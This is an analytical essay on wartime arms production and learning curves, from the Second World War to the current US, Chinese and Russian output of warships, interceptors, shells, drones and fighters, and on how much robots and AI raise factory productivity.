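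Neither side could rely for long on better technology to outweigh differences in the quantity of weapons. In 1941 German troops met Soviet tanks that were better than their own. By 1943 new German models were better than the existing Soviet ones, and Soviet designers had to catch up.

Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, extends the argument to the First World War, where the winning coalition also had more soldiers and more of most weapons. Germany and Austria-Hungary built more field guns, 82,400 to the Allies' 59,900, but the Allies made more than twice as many machine guns and aircraft, and almost 9,000 tanks to Germany's 100 or so.

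Harrison argues that resources decided the result because the two sides became roughly equal in leadership and morale as the war went on. In his account, defeat usually made armies fight harder and correct their mistakes.

Two wars are a small sample, and they are not independent, because much the same group of countries fought Germany in both. Harrison adds that economic strength began to matter only after the attacker's first plan had failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941.

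### Weapons that never reached the front

Phillips O'Brien, a historian at the University of St Andrews, also thinks that equipment decided the war, but he argues that most histories are wrong about where it was destroyed. His chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020) starts with how each country divided its industrial effort. German ground forces received about a third of German munitions output on average. Tanks usually accounted for 5 to 10 percent of output, and aircraft for half or more. The United States, Britain and Japan each devoted at least 70 percent of their output to the war at sea and in the air.

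The great land battles destroyed little of this equipment. O'Brien puts German armor losses at Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943, at about 0.2 percent of annual output. This must mean the output of all munitions, because 0.2 percent of the 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns Germany built that year would be only 21 vehicles. A country could replace such losses with about a day's total munitions production.

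O'Brien describes three ways in which the Allies destroyed Axis weapons before they could fight:

- Attacks on shipping and railways kept raw materials from the factories, so that many weapons never existed. In 1944 Japan could not bring in enough of the bauxite and steel that its empire held in abundance.
- Bombing hit the factories themselves. This did less damage than its advocates had hoped, but it still cost Germany more equipment than land battles did. German aircraft output in the second half of 1943 was 10 percent below plan because of British and American bombing.
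- Finished weapons were lost on the way to the front. As fuel ran short, Germany and Japan cut pilot training, and novices then had to fly new aircraft over long distances in bad weather. From 1943 the Axis lost as many aircraft this way as in direct combat, and Japan at times lost twice as many.

If an air force loses as many aircraft in transit as in combat, half of its replacement aircraft never reach combat. Doubling factory output would only make up for the transit losses, and better pilot training and more fuel could do the same without extra aircraft.

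O'Brien measures the war by the value of equipment, which understates the eastern front, where most of the German soldiers killed in the war died. His argument doesn't weaken the case that production mattered, because Allied factories built the bombers and warships that stopped Axis weapons from reaching the front. It does suggest that planners should count the weapons that reach the front with fuel and a trained crew, instead of those that leave the factory.

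### France, the Soviet Union and Germany's last full year

France fell in six weeks in 1940, although Britain and France together had a prewar GDP about 25 percent larger than that of Germany and Austria. The historian David Edgerton, in another chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War*, notes that Britain built more aircraft that year than any other country and only slightly fewer tanks than Germany. He attributes the defeat to the loss of the French army in battle. Britain built combat aircraft at a rate of about 1,000 every six weeks in 1940, so doubling output on the day the Germans attacked would have added only another 1,000 before France fell, most of them too late to affect the fighting.

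The Soviet Union's survival in 1941 and 1942 is harder to classify. The invasion cut Soviet GDP by about a third, to 70 percent of Germany's in 1942. A poor country under such an attack would normally have collapsed, as Russia did in the First World War. Instead, the Soviet government moved 44 percent of national output from civilian to military use in two years. In 1942 the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns as Germany, and nearly twice as many combat aircraft.

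The Soviet Union made more weapons than Germany, and made them earlier, even though most of the obvious differences favored Germany. In *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, Harrison rules out other explanations and attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. This case is evidence against the idea that the side with the larger economy wins, but it supports the idea that the side that makes more arms does. It also suggests that methods of production can matter more than resources.

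However, new output can't explain how the Soviet Union got through the first months. It entered the war with very large stocks of weapons, many already obsolete. These stocks, along with its enormous territory and reserves of soldiers, gave it time to move factories out of the invaders' path and restart them.

Germany's arms output rose steeply in 1944 while it was losing the war. It built 34,100 combat aircraft, up from 19,300 the year before, and 18,300 tanks and self-propelled guns, up from 10,700. Part of the reason it still lost is that the Allies were making more than twice as many of each as the Axis, and had been well ahead for two years. In his 1988 article, Harrison judges that Germany's acceleration came too late to close the gap. The extra aircraft also achieved less than their number suggests. Germany lacked the fuel to fly them and to train pilots properly, and O'Brien reports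 that its hurriedly built factories were turning out more aircraft with undetected faults.

The first premise therefore needs two qualifications. Output decided this war because neither side won before new production arrived, and weapons helped only when they reached the front with crews and fuel. AI that triples missile production would do little for a state that can't get its missiles past a blockade.

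### The learning curve

Historians often explain the rise in wartime output by learning, meaning that plants needed less labor for each weapon as they gained experience. Theodore Wright, an engineer in the American aircraft industry, described this pattern in 1936. In the form that analysts now commonly use, his formula is:

y = ax^(−b)

Here x is the number of aircraft a plant has built so far, y is the labor that went into the latest one, and a is the labor that went into the first. The exponent b measures how steeply labor falls.

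On an 80 percent learning curve, each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cuts the labor per aircraft to 80 percent of what it was. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The nth aircraft takes n^(−b) times as many hours as the first, where 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.322. The hundredth therefore takes about 23 percent as many hours as the first, or 23,000, and the thousandth takes about 11,000.

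The gains come quickly at first and then slow down. To halve the labor each aircraft takes, a plant on this curve has to raise the total number it has built 8.6-fold, which is easy after ten aircraft but very hard after ten thousand.

The curve gives a moderate advantage to whichever rival has built more. A state that has built three times as many of a given missile as its rival needs about 30 percent less labor to build the next one. If it uses the labor it saves to build more missiles, its lead grows, but much more slowly than its original lead did.

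### Liberty ships and Willow Run

Liberty ships became the standard example of learning in wartime production. They were plain cargo ships that American yards mass-produced from a simplified British design, because German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. President Roosevelt announced the program in January 1941, when many of the yards did not yet exist. The first ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of December 1941.

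By 1943 the yards took about six weeks on average to build a Liberty ship. They welded hulls together instead of riveting them, which was faster and easier to teach. They also built large sections away from the slipway and lifted them into place with cranes, so that many crews could work on one ship without getting in each other's way. The yards completed about 2,700 Liberty ships in all, and their busiest year was 1943.

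In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, run by the industrialist Henry Kaiser, launched the most famous of these ships, the *Robert E. Peary*, less than five days after laying its keel. This was a publicity feat for which workers had prepared large sections in advance, so it is a misleading guide to normal practice. Build times in general also exaggerate the gain in productivity, since a yard can finish a ship in fewer days by putting more people to work on it.

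Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, had a much slower start. In early 1941, the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited the San Diego factory that made the B-24, a four-engine bomber, and thought the workers were fitting each aircraft together the way a tailor makes a suit. Ford planned instead to build one bomber an hour on an assembly line, and began work on the site that spring.

The Willow Run plant turned out its first complete bomber in September 1942. By the end of that year it had finished only about 56, and critics had nicknamed it "Will It Run". The plant didn't come close to one bomber an hour until 1944, three years after Sorensen's visit.

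Ford had made its tooling from hard steel, as it did for cars. Such tooling suited making very large numbers of identical parts, but combat kept revealing weaknesses in the bomber, and every correction could require new tools. Willow Run was also far from most workers' homes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), a study of American aircraft plants, cites a history reporting that up to 50 percent of the plant's workers quit each month.

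The armed forces eased the problem of design changes across the aircraft industry by agreeing to buy standard models, which separate modification centers then adapted for particular missions. Factories could keep building the same design while the aircraft continued to change, but each aircraft needed a second round of work.

### How much of it was learning

A curve can fall for reasons other than experience. During the same months, a shipyard may buy better cranes, a technique invented elsewhere may spread, and the government may send its largest orders to plants that are already improving. Four studies of different parts of this problem find that experience mattered less than traditionally thought.

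Many accounts of Liberty shipbuilding treated the yards' equipment as roughly fixed, so any increase in output per hour looked like learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found from government records that the yards had kept investing heavily in equipment. Once he accounted for this investment, experience explained considerably less of the increase.

He also found signs that the yards had gained some of their speed by lowering quality. Cracks appeared in many of the welded hulls, and a few ships broke in two. But Thompson's estimates, as quoted by Ilzetzki, imply that learning still cut the labor per ship by about 14 to 16 percent with each doubling of the number of ships built.

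Ilzetzki digitized the monthly reports that every American aircraft maker had to file during the war. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, and record the hours of labor that went into the last aircraft delivered each month, the floor space in use and the number of shifts. In these data, the plants that ended up with the most experience had already been more productive a year earlier. High productivity had attracted orders, so the traditional learning curve, which attributes productivity to experience, partly reversed cause and effect.

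To isolate the effect of orders, Ilzetzki needed changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's own performance. He used the total output of all other production lines that made the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or transports, because the military chose between these types mainly for strategic reasons. In August 1943, for instance, 60 of 376 American bombers failed to return from a raid on Schweinfurt in Germany, which was beyond the range of their escorts. The losses made the case for more fighter escorts overwhelming, and fighter plants then got more orders whether or not they were efficient.

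The published estimate is that a 1 percent increase in demand raised a production line's total factor productivity by about 0.4 percent within a year. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling a line's orders would let it make about a third more aircraft from the same labor and capital. Earlier estimates were lower, at 0.2 percent in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides and about a third of a percent in the 2023 working paper. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

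Productivity rose most in plants that were already stretched. A plant with idle machines and short shifts can meet a new order by using its machines more and lengthening its shifts, without changing how it works. In a plant already running long shifts, overtime, tired workers and crowded floors make each extra aircraft more expensive to build by the old method, so reorganizing is worth the trouble. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". In the 2023 version of the paper, productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand was 60 to 100 percent higher in heavily used plants than in the others.

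Overtime does not explain these results. The typical plant used its capacity most intensively at the end of 1942 and less intensively after that, while productivity rose sharply in 1943. Its average working week also fell from nearly 50 hours to about 45. Quality is harder to check, because Ilzetzki knows of no systematic inspection records. But he found that the modification centers, which also repaired factory faults, did not take on more staff when the plants they served became more productive.

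*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) covers a much wider range of military products. In peacetime, a product's total output grows steadily over time, so researchers can hardly tell whether its costs fall because manufacturers gain experience or because technology in general improves. War production rose and then fell, which partly separates the two effects. The study found that roughly half of the fall in costs came from manufacturers' own production experience and the rest from progress that this experience does not explain.

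In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economic historian Alexander Field found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944. The same labor and capital therefore produced about 11 percent less in 1944 than in 1941.

Field's result is compatible with large gains in aircraft plants. When a carmaker switches to tanks, it stops using most of what it knows about cars and starts at the beginning of a new learning curve. Wartime manufacturers also faced shortages of materials, which some hoarded. Total arms output still rose sharply because the government moved so many workers and machines into making arms. The learning curve for a single weapon doesn't include the losses at factories that gave up those workers or stopped making familiar products.

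Production experience also fades. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied cost records from a commercial aircraft maker and found that its past production did less to lower costs as time passed, and that only part of the benefit carried over to the next model. A plant that built thousands of missiles some years ago may therefore have to relearn much of the work.

### Which gains AI might repeat

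American plants' monthly aircraft deliveries grew about 3.5-fold between January 1942 and the peak of production, according to Ilzetzki. Hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold. Deliveries therefore rose about 40 percent relative to labor and floor space, a gain that came from everything else, including better methods and standard designs. In proportional terms, more labor and space account for a little over 70 percent of the growth in the number of aircraft. Methods look more important if output is measured in tons, because aircraft were getting larger, and they may then account for half of the growth or more.

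If AI improved production methods as much as wartime managers did, but added no workers or buildings, a state would therefore get about 40 percent more aircraft of the same kind. To get 3.5 times as many, it would also need much more labor and floor space. Robots might supply some of the labor, but the state would first have to build them.

Many of the better methods consisted of handling information, a kind of work that AI could take over. At its Seattle plant, Boeing abolished the central stockroom for finished parts and scheduled small batches to reach each workstation as needed. It also divided each aircraft into more sections so that more people could work on it at once. Labor productivity there rose by 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. The workforce became less skilled over the same period, so individual workers' experience is unlikely to have been the cause.

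Douglas Aircraft introduced three-dimensional cutaway drawings that new workers could understand without much training. Plants across the industry also sent more work to outside suppliers, whose share of the hours needed to build a typical aircraft rose from about 10 percent to 30 percent. Using more suppliers worked only if thousands of parts arrived in the right order, and a postwar study that Ilzetzki quotes describes the enormous amount of clerical work this required.

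AI might also let a plant skip the slowest part of the learning curve by working out assembly problems in simulation. If a plant on an 80 percent curve could start at the efficiency it would normally reach after 100 aircraft, its first hundred would take almost 40 percent less labor. Over the first thousand, the saving would be only about 14 percent, because the plant would have learned most of the same lessons early in the run without AI. The tool would therefore help most with new weapons and short production runs.

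The American aircraft industry's most important production methods already existed before the war. Carmakers had used assembly lines and interchangeable parts for decades, but aircraft makers considered their product too complicated, and prewar orders were too small to justify the expense. Aircraft makers adopted these methods when orders became too large for the old ones. AI may likewise spread through civilian factories well before it reaches arms plants, if governments keep ordering weapons in small, irregular batches. A state that places large, steady orders might then gain more from AI than a rival with better software and few orders.

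Even with large orders, arms production took years to increase. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, a goal that two leading economists thought was beyond the country's capacity. American industry built about twice that number in 1944. The Liberty ship program took more than two years to go from announcement to peak output, and the Willow Run bomber plant took about three to go from plan to full production. Britain began rearming in 1935, and its munitions output leveled off in 1943.

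The United States also had advantages that a state at war may lack. It was at peace for the first 19 months after Roosevelt's call, had many unemployed workers at the start, and built its weapons where enemy bombers couldn't reach them. Building factories, making tools and recruiting workers took up much of the four years, so an AI that improved only the assembly line would have shortened that time by much less than its effect on productivity suggests.

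## What the United States, China and Russia can build today

The United States outbuilt every other country in the Second World War. Today, the largest producer among the great powers varies by weapon. China is well ahead of the United States in producing surface warships and small drones, and probably slightly ahead in fighters. Russia makes far more artillery shells than the United States.

Published figures count different events, which can be years apart. A ship is launched when its hull enters the water, delivered when the navy accepts it, and commissioned when it enters service. Capacity is what a plant could make with enough orders, workers and parts, so it can be much larger than output.

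### Warships

China commissioned at least 15 large surface warships in 2025. The Maritime Executive's *China continued shipbuilding dominance in 2025, raking in most orders* lists an aircraft carrier, a large amphibious ship, at least seven destroyers and six frigates. All came from yards of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state group that builds most of the country's warships. Naval News' *Reviewing the Chinese Navy in 2025* counts seven or eight destroyers, all Type 052Ds, which displace a little over 7,000 tons and have 64 missile launch cells each. Observers compile these counts largely from satellite images and photographs on Chinese social media, so they may miss a ship or assign it to the wrong year.

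The US Navy commissioned one surface warship that year, a small littoral combat ship, and one attack submarine, according to the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2025) in *Who is Planning for War*. The year was unusually poor, with no new destroyers. The gap is narrower over a longer period. Army Recognition's *China commissions 35th Type 052D destroyer* estimates that the US Navy added 18 to 20 destroyers while China added about 35 Type 052Ds. This comparison excludes China's larger Type 055, of which 14 have been launched, so the real gap in destroyers is somewhat wider.

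China recently overtook the United States in launching nuclear submarines. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, found that China launched ten between 2021 and 2025 and the United States seven. In the previous five years, China launched three and the United States seven, according to Army Recognition's *China surpasses US in nuclear submarine production*.

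China's total is uncertain because few outsiders see the shipyard. The submarine half of Naval News' *Reviewing The Chinese Navy In 2025* estimates that China had built seven submarines of its newest attack type by late 2025, with perhaps two or three in service. The estimate rests partly on satellite images with a resolution of ten meters per pixel. Older submarines return to the same yard for repair, where observers can mistake them for new ones. The IISS total includes ballistic missile submarines, but Naval News saw no sign of newly built ones in the 2025 images.

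China also starts from a much smaller nuclear submarine fleet of about a dozen older boats plus the new ones. The United States has nearly 50 attack submarines alone. IISS researchers still see a gap in quality between Chinese submarines and American or European ones, according to Breaking Defense's *China’s nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026).

Russia builds few large surface warships but still completes about one or two nuclear submarines a year. Its navy received the attack submarine *Arkhangelsk* in December 2024 and the missile submarine *Knyaz Pozharsky* in July 2025.

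### The claim that China has 230 times the capacity

The most quoted figure about Chinese shipbuilding, that its capacity is about 230 times that of the United States, comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that circulated online in 2023. Trevithick's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports that the Navy confirmed the slide was genuine. The slide puts China's capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and that of the United States at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to one.

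A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that the slide drew on commercially available shipbuilding data and was "not intended as a deep-dive" into China's commercial industry. Others then repeated the number without that warning. CSIS's *Unpacking China’s Naval Buildup* attributed it to the slide, but Asia Times presented it as an assessment by the Congressional Research Service.

Gross tonnage measures the space inside a ship and reflects little of the work of building one. A large, mostly empty cargo ship has a far higher gross tonnage than a destroyer packed with weapons and electronics. One container ship of the largest class measures over 200,000 gross tons, more than twice the slide's figure for the entire American industry.

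The slide's "capacity" also looks much like ordinary commercial output. *Ship Wars*, a CSIS study by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2025), compiles records for the 307 Chinese yards active from 2019 to 2024. Those yards built about 164 million gross tons of commercial ships, or 27 million a year, which is close to the slide's figure. The ratio is so large mainly because the United States has almost stopped building merchant ships, with 0.11 percent of world commercial output in 2024. If American yards had built one more 50,000-ton ship, the ratio would have fallen from 232 to 155.

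Counts of actual warships give much smaller ratios:

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide's shipbuilding capacity, gross tons | 23.25 million | under 100,000 | over 232 |
| Surface warships commissioned in 2025 | at least 15 | 1 | at least 15 |
| Destroyers over about a decade (Type 052D and Arleigh Burke) | about 35 | 18 to 20 | just under 2 |
| Nuclear submarines launched, 2021 to 2025 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |

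The 230-fold figure would still matter if China could turn its commercial yards over to warships. Funaiole and colleagues give reasons to think that it could do so to some extent. Commercial and naval shipbuilding use much the same steel, techniques, workers and docks. CSSC earned only 23 percent of its revenue from defense in 2023, so it has a great deal of civilian work that it could postpone. In 2016 one of its entities transferred the assets of a large commercial yard at Qingdao to a builder of submarines. (The Navy's slide puts the naval share of Chinese shipbuilding revenue above 70 percent, which is hard to reconcile with CSSC's accounts.)

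Only 12 of the 307 yards, however, are CSSC yards known to build warships for the Chinese navy. Their commercial output alone averaged 4.7 million gross tons a year, at least 47 times the American total. But very few yards do the most demanding work. Bohai builds all of China's nuclear submarines, and Dalian and Jiangnan build its destroyers. An older essay, The National Interest's *Steaming Ahead, Course Uncertain*, found that the naval side of the industry had by far the best funding, facilities, designers and workers, which suggests that an average commercial yard would struggle to take over naval work.

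Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that an aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. Unofficial estimates put the price of China's third carrier at $6 billion to $8 billion, about 50 times the $130 million to $140 million price of a new supertanker. Most of the carrier's cost therefore probably comes from things that a commercial yard doesn't make and that spare docks and welders would not supply, such as catapults, radars and weapons.

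Commercial yards could therefore build cargo ships, tankers and landing barges fairly quickly, simple escorts more slowly, and nuclear submarines hardly at all. They might be most valuable for repair, because a damaged destroyer already has its radar and launch cells and may mostly need a dock, steel and welders. According to the Navy's slide, China has more than 50 dry docks big enough for an aircraft carrier.

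American shipyards have much less capacity to convert. In *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, testimony to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Oakley (2026) said that each existing naval yard can build only certain types of ship, and that the shrunken commercial industry has little spare capacity to help them.

### American delays and the money spent on submarines

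Oakley testified in April 2026 that Navy ships had arrived late and over budget for two decades. The latest destroyers were 22 to 58 months behind schedule, up from 8 to 33 months a year earlier. The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles and is the Navy's top priority, was at least 18 months late. Together, the 11 most recent first-of-class ships cost at least $8 billion more than planned.

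The U.S. Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates for more than $3.4 billion before their design was finished. More than three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87 percent complete. In November 2025 the Navy canceled four of the six. GAO calculates that the Navy has spent over $20 billion on small warships, including the earlier littoral combat ships, without getting the capabilities it needed.

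GAO found that commercial buyers and builders usually design and deliver large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, while the US Navy commonly takes more than ten for a new type. Warships are harder to build, but GAO attributes part of the difference to the fact that commercial firms usually finish the design before they start building.

The government has spent more than $10 billion since 2018 on the firms that build submarines and their parts. Yet in June 2025 the yards were still building Virginia-class attack submarines at a rate of one a year, half the Navy's goal. Oakley said the Pentagon doesn't know how much more money it will need. The two studies it used to justify recent requests met none of the five standards GAO applies to such studies, which include comparing alternatives and explaining assumptions.

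There has been some improvement since then. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*, reported in November that the Navy expected two more Virginia-class submarines within two months, which would make four deliveries in 14 months. That rate, more than three a year, mainly reflects late boats finishing close together. Hours worked on submarine construction, a better sign of lasting change, rose from 22 million in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026, although extra hours raise output only if the yards use them well.

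Submarine repair improved faster than construction. The total delay across submarines in maintenance fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 500 in fiscal 2026. Ten submarines joined or rejoined the fleet in the past year, of which two were new and eight came out of maintenance.

The US Navy wants two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia-class submarine a year. *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) reports that Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the programs, hopes to reach that rate by 2031, a year before the date the head of the Navy gave Congress. Gaucher has frozen the Virginia design except for changes required for safety or urgent military need. He also wants outside suppliers to build and fit out more of each hull section so that the two submarine yards can focus on assembly and testing. American industry used both methods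 in the Second World War.

### Interceptors and other missiles

The war that the United States began against Iran in early 2026 used up missiles much faster than factories could replace them. *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production* (Giangreco, 2026) cites CSIS estimates that the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriot interceptors and 38 percent of its THAAD interceptors by the summer. Patriot defends a fairly small area against aircraft and missiles, while THAAD destroys ballistic missiles at much higher altitudes. Both figures are outside estimates because the Pentagon does not publish its stocks. If they are right, the remaining Patriots would last a little over half as long in a second war as the ones already used, at the same rate of fire.

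Since January 2026, the Pentagon has responded with framework agreements, in which it tells manufacturers how much it intends to buy over as long as seven years so that they will invest in bigger plants. CSIS reported in July that these plans would raise annual capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot interceptor, from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030. Annual capacity for THAAD interceptors would rise from 96 to 400. Manufacturers also plan to make more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 1,900 AMRAAM air-to-air missiles and 500 SM-6 naval missiles a year.

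These figures are targets rather than deliveries. Lockheed Martin reported delivering 620 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025, and some of each year's output goes to foreign buyers. Giangreco notes that Congress must approve the money for the increase every year.

Even if production goes to plan, most of the extra interceptors will arrive after 2027. Suppose PAC-3 MSE output rises in equal steps from 600 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030. The plants would make 6,500 over the five years, compared with 3,000 at the old rate, but only 350 of the extra 3,500 would arrive by the end of 2027. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's long-term goal is nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Building that many would take 20 years at the old combined rate and just under six at the planned one.

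The Pentagon also wants cheaper missiles. The Air Force hopes to buy nearly 27,000 cruise missiles over five years at $218,000 each. That would cost about as much as 1,300 of the Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles, which cost nearly $4.5 million each. The cheaper missile will not do everything the expensive one does, and CSIS cautioned in July that the cheaper weapons were not yet in production.

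China doesn't publish its missile output. Freymann and Halem (2025) write in their Texas National Security Review article *The Arsenal of Democracy* that China has thousands of precision missiles, as well as plants designed to expand production quickly in a crisis. They put the American stock of Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles at only about 400.

Estimates of Russian arms production come largely from Ukraine, its enemy in the war. In mid-2025 Ukrainian military intelligence believed that Russia was making 60 to 70 Iskander-M ballistic missiles a month, or about 700 to 850 a year. That would be more than the number of PAC-3 MSE interceptors Lockheed delivered in 2025, and defenders often fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile.

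### Artillery shells and drones

The United States made about 14,000 155 mm shells a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making only about 40,000 and had moved the target to 2026. Money for new plants was available by then, but building and equipping them took longer than planners expected.

The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 and delivered about half on time. It then aimed for the capacity to make 2 million a year by the end of 2025. As with the American interceptors, actual output could be lower than capacity.

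Estimates of Russia's artillery ammunition production vary widely because they cover different types of munitions. RUSI researchers reported in early 2024 that Russian industry expected to make 1.3 million 152 mm shells and 800,000 122 mm shells that year. A NATO estimate that CNN published a month later put production of all artillery munitions at about 250,000 a month, or 3 million a year. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated about 7 million for 2025, a figure that also includes mortar rounds and rockets. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than four times the American rate of mid-2025.

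The gaps are widest in small drones. President Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, compared with nearly 2 million in Ukraine that year and roughly 4 million in 2025. Both governments have reason to publicize large numbers. Most of these drones are cheap and carry a few kilograms at most.

The Pentagon's main drone program aims to field some 300,000 by the end of 2027 for $1.1 billion. Ukraine built that many about every four weeks in 2025. China's military drone output is unknown, but the Chinese company DJI dominates the world's civilian market. Freymann and Halem think its factories could switch quickly to military production, and they judge that China already outproduces the United States and its allies "by orders of magnitude."

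### Combat aircraft

Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35 fighters in 2025, up from 110 the year before, but production did not rise nearly as much. For a year until July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s because an upgrade wasn't ready. Lockheed kept building them at about 156 a year and stored them, and many of the 2025 deliveries were these stored jets. A large share of F-35s goes to allies, who might not join an American war.

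China publishes no production figures for fighters. Outside analysts, who work from serial numbers and satellite images of factories, generally estimate that it builds 100 or more J-20 stealth fighters a year and a similar number of J-16s, a heavier non-stealth type. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the Senate in April 2025 that China was building 1.2 fighters for every American one. That lead is much smaller than China's lead in surface warships, and it could disappear if the American total includes F-35s built for allies.

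Russia's state aircraft company announces deliveries in batches but usually doesn't say how many aircraft are in each. Outside counts are typically two or three dozen new combat aircraft a year. At that rate, Russia can replace fighters only slowly, though it can replace artillery shells in large numbers.

### What the studies blame

*Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy* (Jones and Palmer, CSIS, 2024) compares the American and Chinese arms industries and concludes that China's was increasingly on a wartime footing while most of America's remained on a peacetime one. It repeats the 230-fold shipbuilding figure, but also bases its case on American contracting rules, thin supply chains and a lack of steady orders. CSIS's progress report of July 2026 finds that orders and investment have since risen sharply. Spending commitments for munitions, for example, were 330 percent higher than in 2010.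 But the report cautions that plans are not the same as results, and that replacing the missiles fired at Iran will take years.

The White House's economic report for 2026 puts more weight on how the government buys weapons. Its chapter on the arms industry, *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base*, argues that a firm has little reason to build a larger plant when the government is its only real customer and Congress decides each year how much to buy. The number of major aerospace and defense contractors fell from more than 50 in the 1990s to five in the early 2000s, and only half of the Pentagon's contract money now goes through competitive bidding. Contractors also shifted their earnings toward dividends and share buybacks after 2000. The chapter defends the administration's own policies, so its praise for recent reforms deserves more suspicion than its account of the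 problem, which agrees with most of the independent studies.

These works disagree most about money. The White House blames a generation of underinvestment. Freymann and Halem agree that the United States should spend somewhat more, but they think choosing the right programs matters more than the total. Their priorities are munitions, drones and submarines, and they call a one-time rebuilding of the submarine industry the most important single investment in deterrence. GAO's evidence gives reason for caution about that recommendation, because the first $10 billion went out without a full plan and had not raised the submarine production rate to its target by mid-2025. But new plants and trained workers take years to show results, and the rise in construction hours in 2026 may partly result from that money.

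None of these studies attributes the United States' falling behind mainly to a lack of advanced technology in its factories. Freymann and Halem say that America still has its technological edge but is losing the ability to field that technology in large numbers. The White House briefly discusses automation, 3D printing and digital models of products near the end of its chapter, as ways to speed up work once firms have a reason to invest.

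Better production technology would therefore have done little to raise missile output when orders limited it. A plant with an order for 500 missiles would still have made 500, but with fewer workers. Better technology matters more once orders exceed what the plants can make, as they already do for submarines. If the yards needed 10 percent fewer hours for each boat and had enough parts, the same workforce could build about 11 percent more boats. By adding workers, the Navy increased labor hours by roughly three times that percentage in a single year, but those workers can come from other yards. Representatives of one Coast Guard shipbuilder told GAO that the company lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised wages with the Navy's help.

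## What robots and AI have done for factory productivity

When a plant has more orders than it can fill, better production technology can raise its output. Civilian factories offer the best evidence of how much, because they have used industrial robots for decades and some had started using AI by 2021. So far, robots have a clearly better record than AI.

### How AI can make a plant produce more

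Suppose a pump factory's slowest step is a machine that cuts the metal housings. The factory plans to run it for 120 hours a week, but breakdowns and waiting reduce that to 84. The machine cuts ten housings an hour and 90 percent of them pass inspection, so the factory gets 756 good housings a week.

*Predictive maintenance* increases the hours a machine runs. Software monitors the machine's vibration, temperature and power use and warns when a bearing is wearing out, so mechanics can replace it during a planned stop. If that brings the running time to 96 hours, the factory makes 864 good housings, or 14 percent more.

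Scheduling software also keeps machines running for more hours by sequencing jobs so that there are fewer waits for parts or tool changes. It helps most in plants that make many different products. Even if total output stays the same, it can shorten lead times because each order spends less time in a queue.

*Visual inspection* software searches camera images for defects. It can raise output by helping workers fix the cause of defects. If it catches the first bad housing, for example, a worker can replace a worn cutting tool before it ruins fifty more. If the pass rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, the factory makes 798 usable housings instead of the original 756. The software also saves inspectors' hours, but that raises output only if inspection was slowing production.

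*Design for manufacture* cuts labor hours and cycle time, the time a machine spends on each part. Software can suggest a simpler housing that takes five minutes to cut instead of six, so the machine makes twelve an hour, or 20 percent more. Simplifying a part made on less busy machines would cut costs without raising output.

Writing a program for a computer-controlled cutting machine takes skilled labor because the program must specify every movement of the tool. AI can draft the program and sometimes finds a faster path for the tool. Saving engineers' time increases output only if the machine would otherwise have stood idle until the program was ready.

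A conventional robot repeats one motion and needs every part in exactly the same place. AI that interprets camera images lets a robot pick up parts that vary in shape or lie loose in a bin. This replaces labor hours, and it raises output if the plant can't hire enough workers, if the robot works through the night, or if it does the slowest step faster than a person.

With better maintenance, inspection and design combined, the machine would make 1,094 good housings a week, 45 percent more than before. But if the welders can handle only 900, the factory makes 900 pumps, a gain of 19 percent. Because a large improvement at one machine can produce a much smaller one across the plant, studies of entire firms and industries are more useful.

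### Gains from industrial robots

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, when very few factory robots used AI. It estimates that the growing use of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, or about 5 percent more output per hour over the whole period. The average includes industries that hardly used robots, so the gain in car plants, for example, was probably larger.

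*How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) found that robots had no significant effect on total hours worked, which suggests that firms mostly used the productivity gain to make more rather than to cut hours.

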